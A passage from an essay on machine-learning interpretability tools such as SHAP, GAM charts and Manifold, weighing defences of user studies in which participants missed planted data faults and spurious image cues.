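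But even a participant with four years of experience saw no "red flags" in the rearranged charts. Training in reading charts wouldn't have helped the students in the slice study much, because they were looking at ordinary photographs. They wrongly assumed that a description of the selected images was true of all similar images. Training people to test their hypotheses might help more.

Another defence is that the tasks were artificial. Kaur and colleagues admit that they can't be sure their set-up was realistic enough. Most of their eleven participants were unfamiliar with the census data, whereas an engineer at Uber would know her own data well and could spend weeks on a problem. But she would have to work out for herself which feature to examine, while the researchers pointed participants to it in their questions. Engineers could therefore do better or worse in real work than the participants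 did in the study. The objection applies less to the slice study, which used everyday objects and the model's natural errors.

A third defence, often a correct one, is that the studies used the wrong tool for the question. Listing the distinct values in the employer column would reveal the duplicate names faster than a SHAP chart would. An engineer who suspects that a model relies on blurred backgrounds can blur some images and query the model again.

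However, this defence assumes that the user already knows what kind of fault to look for. Adebayo and colleagues designed their study so that users didn't know the clue. Many people also expect too much of a tool, and some in the survey thought that GAM or SHAP charts could check automatically for unfair outcomes. Manifold's users face a similar difficulty when nobody recorded the cause of an error as a feature. The tool can show them which predictions are wrong, but the cause won't appear in its ranking.
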